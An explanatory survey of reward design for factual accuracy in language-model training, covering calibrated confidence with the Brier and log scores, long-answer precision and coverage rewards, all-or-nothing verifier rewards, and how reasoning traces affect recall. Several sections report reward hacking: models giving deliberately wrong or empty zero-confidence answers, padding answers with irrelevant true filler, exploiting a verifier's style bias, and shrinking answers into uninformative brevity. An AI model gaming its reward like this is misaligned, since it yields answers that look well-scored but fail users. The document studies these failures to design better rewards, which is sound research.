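A ternary reward fixes, during training, the confidence level above which the model should answer rather than abstain. Training can instead have the model state a probability with each answer and score it with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for an honest probability. The application can then set its own threshold.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine correctness with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

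reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if the model states the true probability that its answer is right. For example, a guess with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09 if the model states 30%, but −0.27 if it states 90%. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

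Correctness has to be part of this reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero. These answers were useless, but the model was perfectly calibrated because they were always wrong.

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. It gives log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the penalty for a confident error has no limit. Even with 1 added for correctness, an honest answer earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model does better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

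Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task where a model had to predict the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, while with the Brier score it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score gave slightly lower accuracy than the Brier score but didn't cause a collapse.

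Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. The six other tests included TriviaQA and SimpleQA without documents. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

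| Training | HotpotQA, correct | HotpotQA, calibration error | Six other tests, correct | Six other tests, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Abstention reward of 0.5 | 62.1% | 0.31 | 54.0% | 0.35 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
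| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar tests, the average gap of 21 points is still large, so a developer who hides answers below 70% confidence can't assume that the rest are right at least 70% of the time. The comparison with the abstention reward is also a little unfair, because Damani and colleagues didn't allow that model to abstain during the test and asked it for confidence figures it had never learned to give.

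*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score without a correctness term, but avoids the collapse by training only the confidence. The model first answers a TriviaQA question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. PPO updates only the confidence step, so the reward can't encourage deliberately wrong answers. The method also limits how close the confidence can get to 0 or 1, which keeps the penalty finite. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.35 on TriviaQA when asked for its confidence. Sampling several answers and measuring their agreement reduced this to 0.11, but requires extra computation for every question. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report that their training substantially improves calibration and carries over to medical and common-sense questions. The training doesn't change the answers, so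 it can't improve recall.

Neither method teaches a model to abstain. Under the Brier reward, a model that gives an answer with a 5% chance of being right, and states 5% confidence, still earns slightly more than if it gave no answer. Wei and colleagues object that even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge if it always answers. This matters most when users see the answer directly and may ignore the stated confidence. If software can withhold low-confidence answers or send them to a person, stated confidence is more flexible than training the model to abstain, because the threshold can be changed without retraining.

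Having a model state its confidence can also make its responses longer. Damani and colleagues asked their model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, and its responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for a model trained on correctness alone. Telling the trained model to skip the analysis reduced the average to 113 tokens. Accuracy barely changed, and calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the correctness-only model's 0.37.

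## Scoring long answers for precision, coverage and relevance

If a long answer is rewarded only for factual precision, a model can get a perfect score by making a single safe claim. For example, it could answer a question about Burkina Faso by saying only that it is a country in Africa. Some developers have therefore added reward terms for how much an answer covers and whether it addresses the question. Others have dropped partial credit and check only whether the whole answer is free of errors.

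### A graded reward with three terms

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with this reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if judged better than a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web searches support. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer makes no claims. The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each extra fact count for less than the one before. For the third term, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the prompt and then judges whether that answer or the one being scored is better. A rollout that leaves out the required tags around its reasoning and answer gets a reward of −1.

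Here is the reward for a short, fully correct answer and a long one with some errors, if the judge prefers neither to the reference:

| Answer | First term | Total at λ = 0.01 | Total at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true claims out of 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 40 true claims out of 50 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

At λ = 0.01 the short answer wins easily, although the long one has four times as many true claims. The short answer would still win by 0.01 if μ were 0.1 and the judge preferred only the long answer. At λ = 0.1 the two nearly tie, so the 30 extra true claims roughly offset 10 false ones.

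The formula also implies how sure a model should be before it includes a claim. Adding a claim that has probability q of being true raises the first term on average if q is greater than that term's current value, F / (T + 1). For the answer with 40 true claims out of 50, this threshold is 78%. Setting λ to 0.01 lowers it to 77%, and setting it to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 70%.

Since F / (T + 1) is always below 1, adding a claim that is certain to be true always raises the reward, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the reward therefore favours more claims even when λ is zero. An answer with a single true claim scores 0.5, while an answer with 10 claims, all true, scores 0.91.

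### What each term did

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained with several combinations of the terms. The table gives averages over their six sets of prompts, with win rates against the original model.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
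| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed. The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the win rate fell to 43.5%. Adding the detail term improved both precision and detail but cut the win rate further, to 36.9%. Xilun Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were correct but less relevant. We would expect this from the threshold, because a model is most likely to get general statements right.

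In an extreme case from an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored very well on precision and detail, even though most of it was not about Wildes.

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than 2 points. With relevance in place, a small detail term added about four supported claims per answer and lowered precision by 1 point, but the larger one brought the win rate back below 50%. Xilun Chen and colleagues consider λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 both reasonable. They use λ = 0 for their main model, so the best-known version of this three-part reward has no explicit term for detail.

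Part of the gain in precision came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Xilun Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on its own reasoning traces and answers, choosing the most precise of ten for each prompt. This raised precision to 55.9% but lowered the number of supported claims to 17.5. For the main model, reinforcement learning then added 12 points of precision and 11.5 supported claims. They also tested Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as an alternative, which trains on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. DPO reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, even though the researchers had matched the answers in each pair for length.

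### An independent attempt to reproduce the result

Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with the same base model and the released data, but they had the resources for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original run. They also trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on fact-seeking instructions. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on the instructions. The average reward barely changed during training, so this run is weak evidence about what the full method can do.

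Their analysis of the reward itself is more useful. They used a language model to mark claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt, and found that the reward increased with the number of these filler claims. Their trained model included filler in 36% of its biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for the methods they tested with answers of normal length. The reward therefore permitted filler, but this short run didn't produce an unusual amount of it.

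They also trained once without the relevance term and found no measurable difference. The judge preferred the new answers to the original model's about a third of the time, which added only 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. This is consistent with the 11-point difference in win rate that Xilun Chen and colleagues found, because the shorter run had changed the answers so little that there was less filler to correct. It suggests that developers should check how much the relevance term contributes rather than assume that including it is enough.

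The comparison can also depend on whether the final test counts filler. On fact-seeking instructions, the trained model had slightly higher precision than the original when all supported claims counted (62.4% against 61.8%), but lower precision when only relevant supported claims counted (47.1% against 49.1%). Neither difference is statistically significant. The filter also overestimates the amount of filler. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

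### Counting only claims that the answer needs

Another way to discourage filler is to change what precision measures. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) counts a unit of an answer towards precision only if it is factually correct and necessary. Under this rule, the facts about immigration law would lower the score for the question about Leon Wildes.

Many developers score long answers against a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, and reward the weighted share that the answer includes. This creates the opposite problem to a reward for precision, because an answer can score well while containing a lot of low-quality material. *Eat Your Precision* addresses this with a weighted harmonic mean of precision and rubric coverage, which is low if either is low. With equal weights, perfect precision and 20% coverage give 0.33, while 80% precision and 50% coverage give 0.62. A simple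 average would give 0.60 and 0.65, so it would reward improving the weaker part much less.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for the share of claims that can be checked. This addresses vagueness, which a relevance judge may miss. For example, saying that a politician "had a lasting influence" is relevant to a biography but almost impossible to refute. The paper's overall reward also includes a judge's yes-or-no relevance label and the share of claims that are faithful to the model's own reasoning.

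### Coverage of a checklist

A count of supported claims treats every true fact alike. In KLCF, Li and colleagues instead reward coverage of the checklist of true facts described earlier. The verifier's labels for those facts and the truthfulness model's estimates give three rewards:

- coverage = consistent / (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- precision = consistent / (consistent + contradicted)
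- truthfulness = average probability of being true, over all claims in the answer

Suppose a checklist has 11 facts, and an answer states 6 of them correctly, gets 1 wrong and omits 4. Its coverage is 0.55 and its precision is 0.86. Neither score would change if the answer also contained ten made-up claims outside the checklist, which is why the reward includes a truthfulness term. If truthfulness is 0.80, and the preferred weights are ¼ for coverage, ¼ for precision and ½ for truthfulness, the factual part of the reward is 0.75.

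Li and colleagues add a small reward from a model of human preferences, a penalty of 1 for the wrong format and a penalty for length. The length penalty excludes the reasoning trace. It is zero for answers up to 850 tokens and rises linearly to 1 at 2,048 tokens, so an answer of 1,449 tokens loses 0.5. That penalty is severe, because the three factual terms together can't exceed 1. But it hardly applied to the 14-billion-parameter model, whose responses settled at around 700 tokens, including the reasoning.

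They then varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B directly from its pre-trained state. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, coverage is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1.

| Weights: coverage, precision, truthfulness | LongWiki coverage | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
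| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.512 | 95.4% |
| ¼, ¼, ½ | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, ⅓, ⅔ | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

When the reward included only truthfulness, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but coverage fell from 0.661 to 0.369. With only the two checklist terms, coverage rose slightly and precision fell slightly. Removing the coverage term caused the largest change in the table. When that term had a weight of at least ¼, coverage stayed above its starting value and precision improved by up to 12 points.

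The high win rates overstate the improvement, because the opponent was a raw pre-trained model with ten examples in its prompt and the preference reward trained the new model to write the kind of answer that judges rate highly. A more demanding test started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already follows instructions. Training raised its LongWiki coverage from 0.548 to 0.708 and its precision from 0.548 to 0.580, and the trained model beat the original 97.6% of the time on LongFact. But Li and colleagues told the judge to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness and didn't correct for length, so the longer answers had an advantage.

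A much simpler coverage term achieves a good part of this. In another comparison, Li and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

| Reward | LongWiki coverage | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.503 | 0.532 | – |
| Precision (FActScore) | 0.472 | 0.647 | 29.6% |
| Precision and number of claims | 0.616 | 0.568 | 70.3% |
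| KLCF | 0.663 | 0.597 | 79.3% |

Adding the number of claims to a precision reward closed about three quarters of its coverage gap with KLCF, but KLCF still did better on all three measures. A checklist also limits the benefit of filler, since irrelevant facts that aren't on it don't count toward coverage, though they can still raise the average truthfulness score.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Tong Chen and colleagues use a binary retrieval-augmented reward, which is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and stored web documents, and 0 if it finds any. They instruct the verifier not to count omitted information as an error. They use the same rule for short questions.

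They compared the binary reward with a continuous one, the share of claims that VeriScore marks as supported. Each cell in the table lists the results before training, with the VeriScore reward and with the binary reward, in that order.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, wrong claims | 76.2%, 51.7%, 45.8% | 81.9%, 61.1%, 46.5% |
| WildHallucinations, wrong claims | 47.6%, 29.5%, 29.2% | 50.5%, 32.6%, 28.9% |
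| PopQA, wrong answers | 71.2%, 43.6%, 26.8% | 82.2%, 73.0%, 46.6% |
| GPQA, wrong answers | 50.0%, 41.1%, 28.3% | 55.1%, 51.3%, 37.3% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 54.7%, 42.2%, 53.9% | 41.7%, 38.4%, 43.0% |
| Arena-Hard score | 18.7, 14.9, 17.9 | 12.6, 11.7, 12.5 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6, 59.6, 62.2 | 58.7, 57.5, 58.2 |

(WildHallucinations asks about real people, places and things, many of them obscure. Arena-Hard uses a judge to compare answers to difficult user prompts. The ten general tests also cover mathematics, coding and forced-answer versions of PopQA and GPQA.)

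The binary reward has a clear advantage on long answers for biographies but a negligible one for Qwen3-8B on WildHallucinations. Its advantage is largest on short questions, probably because "I don't know" receives the full reward under the binary scheme but contains no claims for VeriScore to support. The 8-billion-parameter model's abstentions were fairly selective. On the PopQA questions it attempted, its accuracy was 22.3% before training and 40.2% afterwards. On GPQA, the same measure rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

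In the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography and lost almost no correct ones. This greatly reduced hallucination but didn't increase coverage. A developer who wants the model to state more of what it knows needs to reward coverage.

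The usefulness scores partly reflect when training ended. Tong Chen and colleagues stopped a run if it lost more than 10% on any general test, and they ended the VeriScore runs after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit the damage. The VeriScore reward in this comparison also had no relevance term, so the result is evidence against using precision as the only reward, but not against the version with a judge that Xilun Chen and colleagues recommend.

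### Whether all-or-nothing scoring resists hacking

Tong Chen and colleagues argue that partial credit makes a continuous reward easy to exploit. A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or trivially true generalities, and the model they trained with VeriScore did both. Neither helps under the binary reward, because an answer with one false claim scores 0 no matter how many true ones the model adds, and an error-free answer already has the maximum score.

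Their ablations support a more specific version of this argument. Turning VeriScore into a two-valued reward, with a threshold of 0.5, still made the answers less useful. Filler can lift an answer over a threshold, which would explain this. For example, 9 true claims out of 20 is 45%, but adding three true, irrelevant claims makes it 12 out of 23, or 52%. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict again led the model to write correct but less relevant statements. A 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same verifier led the model to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. So the binary reward is protected because no amount of true material can make up for an error, not because it has only two values.

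Requiring every claim to pass removes the incentive to pad answers but encourages the model to say less. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. An empty answer always passes. Nothing in the reward counters this, so the KL penalty has to keep the answers informative. When Tong Chen and colleagues tested a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and a coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. Yet their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without losing much usefulness, so a value that is safe for one training run may not be safe for another.

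Wang and colleagues tried an even stricter rule without a KL penalty. Their reward for long answers is 1 only if the reference material supports every claim. To discourage short answers, they subtract up to 0.2 if the answer contains no more than the question strictly requires. This incentive is weak because a bare answer that is certain to be right still scores 0.8. A more detailed answer scores better on average only if it has more than an 80% chance of being entirely correct. If each claim is 98% likely to be correct, the answer can contain about 11 claims before its chance falls below 80%.

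Qwen3-4B's answers got much shorter when Wang and colleagues scored only the final answer and not the reasoning. On FActScore biographies, its claims per response fell from 16.6 to 5.2 while the share that was correct rose from 28.7% to 52.2%, so the number of correct claims fell from about 4.8 to 2.7. On LongFact, where 89.9% of the claims had been correct before training, the number of correct claims fell from about 20 to 11. Refusals made up about 30% of the responses from the trained Qwen models and accounted for part of the drop on biographies.

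### Prompts where every answer contains an error

All-or-nothing scoring also works poorly on difficult prompts. If all eight rollouts contain an error, they all score 0, and the policy learns nothing from the difference between an answer with one mistake in thirty claims and one with twenty.

How often this happens depends heavily on the verifier. In the KLCF data, Wikipedia contradicted about 4% of the claims. At that rate, if errors are independent and each answer has 30 claims, 29% of answers would pass and 6% of groups of eight would have no passing answer. If the documents contradicted 10% of the claims, 4% of answers would pass and 71% of groups would have no passing answer. A rule that requires support for every claim, like the one Wang and colleagues use, would produce even more ties. They use dynamic sampling to discard tied groups, which avoids wasting an update on them but also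 removes the hardest prompts from training.

Tong Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their groups were tied. They say they left out fine-tuning and DPO versions of the binary reward because its two values made generating the data inefficient for many prompts. Frequent ties would explain this, since DPO needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt.

When only one answer in a group passes, it will usually be one of the shortest, because at a 10% error rate per claim, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time and one with 30 passes 4% of the time. The update then reinforces brevity at least as much as accuracy. A graded reward would also distinguish an answer with 27 true claims out of 30 from one with 20, which is useful when no answer is perfect.

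The results on biographies show that a model can improve despite these ties. About three quarters of Qwen3-8B's claims in biographies were wrong before training, and the binary reward reduced that rate substantially. Tong Chen and colleagues trained on ordinary user prompts, so the model probably learned to leave out doubtful claims on prompts where some rollouts passed, and then did the same when writing about obscure people. It couldn't learn from a tied group which of its long, imperfect answers was closest to the truth. A developer can estimate how often ties will occur by scoring eight answers to each prompt before training. If most groups have no passing answer, a graded reward or easier prompts would give the model more to learn from.

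### The two approaches on the same models

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), who proposed the binary reward, published the comparison in *Only Say What You Know*. They trained four models with both rewards and tested them on five sets of long-answer prompts. Their score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, with coverage capped at 1.

| Model | No training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
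|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, and neither noticeably helped the two smaller Qwen models. This is compatible with the large falls in hallucination that Tong Chen and colleagues report for those models, because a model that makes fewer claims can gain precision while losing coverage. The combined score also does not measure relevance, which Tong Chen and colleagues found to be the continuous reward's weakest area.

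Luo and colleagues ran these models as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune them carefully. Their method uses supervised fine-tuning instead of a reward. It labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, has GPT-5 remove the unreliable material from the answer, and trains the model on the result. It scored 3 to 4 points higher than the better of the two rewards on all four models.

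## How reasoning tokens affect recall, and rewards for facts inside the reasoning

Most of the rewards described so far score only the final answer, but many models write a reasoning trace first. Reasoning helps models recall single facts even when there is nothing to work out, as in "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?", so shortening the trace to save tokens can reduce the number of correct answers. A trace can also contain false statements, and some developers have tried to reduce these by scoring the trace itself.

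### Recall with reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which covers facts such as who wrote a book or who someone is married to. All three models can answer with or without reasoning. Switching modes leaves the weights unchanged, so a model has the same stored knowledge in both.

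With up to 100 answers sampled per question, reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for all three models on both tests. The gain often grew with k, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k. Reasoning therefore brings up correct answers that the model almost never gives without it.

The effect of reasoning on recall matters for training because GRPO can only reinforce a fact that appears in the group of sampled rollouts. If a model answers correctly in 2% of attempts without reasoning and 8% with it, reasoning raises the chance that a group of eight rollouts includes a correct answer from 15% to 49%.

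Breaking a question into steps doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gain. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and reasoning didn't help more on the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning. But there were few such questions, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

Calderon and colleagues similarly found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reverse the order in which Wikipedia states a fact. For example, a model may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models did no worse on reversed questions when they could choose from several options, which suggests that they have stored the fact but have trouble recalling it. A length penalty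 is therefore likely to harm recall most on the obscure facts that developers find hardest to train.

### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find out why reasoning helps. They first replaced each reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified, correct | EntityQuestions, correct |
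|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

(The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second, so the comparison is approximate.)

The filler contains no information, but it gives the model more computation before it answers, because a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain doesn't come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode.

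On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler produced at least three quarters of the gain from real reasoning on a single attempt, but no amount of it matched real reasoning across the full range of pass@k.

The content of the trace must explain the rest. Gekhman and colleagues had a language model extract the facts from each trace, then removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave Gemini the remaining facts in place of its reasoning and had it answer again. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini named the wrong king without reasoning but answered correctly when given a list of the earlier ones, whereas filler of the same length didn't help.

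These short lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. On EntityQuestions they matched the full traces with far fewer tokens. They even helped when the model received them in the prompt with reasoning switched off. A much shorter trace could therefore work nearly as well if it kept the related facts and dropped the search plans and repeated doubts. However, the model had to write the full trace before anyone could extract the list, so these results don't show whether training can teach it to write only the useful facts.

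### False facts in the trace

The related facts come from the model's own memory, so some of them are wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check every fact extracted from 100 reasoning traces per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

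Much of this gap probably reflects the difficulty of the questions, since a model that knows little about a subject will get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared traces for the same question. They fitted a line predicting the accuracy of traces with false facts from the accuracy of clean traces. Its slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no effect. If the line passes through zero, accuracy on a question that clean traces get right half the time would drop to about 42% when the trace contains a false fact. The difference remains, but it is much smaller than the pooled figures suggest. It is also only a correlation, since a poor initial guess may lead to both the false fact and the wrong answer.

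They then estimated how accurate the model would be if it used only its better traces:

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that state only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filtering like this isn't practical for a deployed model, because a system that can search the web for every fact in a trace could search for the answer instead. Checking the facts would be more useful in training, where a reward could make traces without false facts more common. Gekhman and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

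### Returns from more reasoning effort

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested 14 reasoning models at several levels of effort on SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, a set of questions that often require combining several facts. They told most of the models to answer only if sure. Longer reasoning didn't consistently raise accuracy for most models. For example, o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed.

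The models often attempted a different number of questions when they reasoned for longer. On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by more than 15 points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning traces grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by about 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers instead fell by 4.4 points, and it abstained on 93.1% of the questions it no longer got wrong. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if accuracy stays the same, any change in the share of wrong answers must be matched by an opposite change in the share of abstentions.

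Zhao and colleagues also saw signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's traces. In one, the model suggested that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and finally expressed fair confidence in the wrong year. They also report that wrong answers first appeared 17.2% of the way through the trace at high effort and 45.7% at low effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so in a trace of average length, the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The repetition of these answers later in the trace is better evidence that the model was reinforcing its own guess.

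The two studies mostly agree when each type of comparison is considered separately. Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Zhao and colleagues, in their main experiments, compared some reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues also compared reasoning with no reasoning, using the lowest effort or the models' natural output as the reasoning setting. The table shows their results on SimpleQA, with the last column calculated from their figures.

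| Model | Mean reasoning tokens | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Correct among attempts, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 477 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 296 | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 534 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 618 | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
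| Qwen3-14B | 469 | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

With fewer than 500 reasoning tokens on average, GPT-5 doubled its correct answers and made fewer errors, so it clearly recalled more. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42% and got nearly the same share of its attempts right, so its accuracy rose through both better recall and greater willingness to answer. The two Qwen models mostly became more cautious.

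After this first step, accuracy levels off. The instruction to answer only if sure doesn't explain the plateau, because GPT-5's accuracy barely changed with longer reasoning in a version of the test that didn't mention abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when Zhao and colleagues raised the thinking budget from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but nothing more at 2,048. The 256-token limit often cut off their reasoning, and they then tended to abstain.

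Zhao and colleagues explain the plateau with information theory. Reasoning can't add information about the answer that the model doesn't already contain. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds an amount of information I about the right one, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m

For a birthday the model never saw in training, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must be wrong at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. This bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time. The bound doesn't rule out the gains Calderon and colleagues found, because a stored fact that the model can't recall still counts towards I.

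An experiment with GPT-5 mini supports this distinction. On a set of hard research questions, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search for documents. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Qwen3-32B gained a lot in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues, while the smaller Qwen models gained nothing here. The difference could come from model size, from the instruction to abstain, or from counting one answer instead of up to 100. Still, for simple factual questions, cutting a trace from several thousand tokens to several hundred seems unlikely to lose much recall, but removing it entirely can lose a great deal. These figures come from already trained models, so a model trained under a length penalty may respond differently.

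### Rewarding each sentence of the reasoning

If false facts in the trace lead to wrong answers, a reward could target them directly. Li and Ng examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), splits the trace into sentences and compares each one with Wikipedia passages stored with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The reward for the whole rollout is

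reward = correctness + average sentence score

where correctness is 1 or 0. A correct answer whose trace has two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted scores 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The sentence scores carry a lot of weight here. A wrong answer with a fully supported trace scores 1, more than a correct answer with a fully contradicted one, which scores 0.

FSPO also lets the advantage vary between tokens in the same rollout. When a rollout's advantage is positive, FSPO makes it negative for the tokens of any contradicted sentence, so the update discourages that sentence while reinforcing the others. It also reinforces supported sentences in a rollout with a negative advantage by making the advantage positive for their tokens. Only the sign changes, not the size, so a supported sentence oddly gets more reinforcement in a very bad rollout than in a slightly bad one.

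Li and Ng trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require several facts. The table shows the share of truthful or correct responses.

| Model | TruthfulQA, before → after | HaluEval, before → after | HalluQA, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
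| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

These gains include the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. Two of the models also started well below chance on HaluEval, so part of their gain may come from following the test's format.

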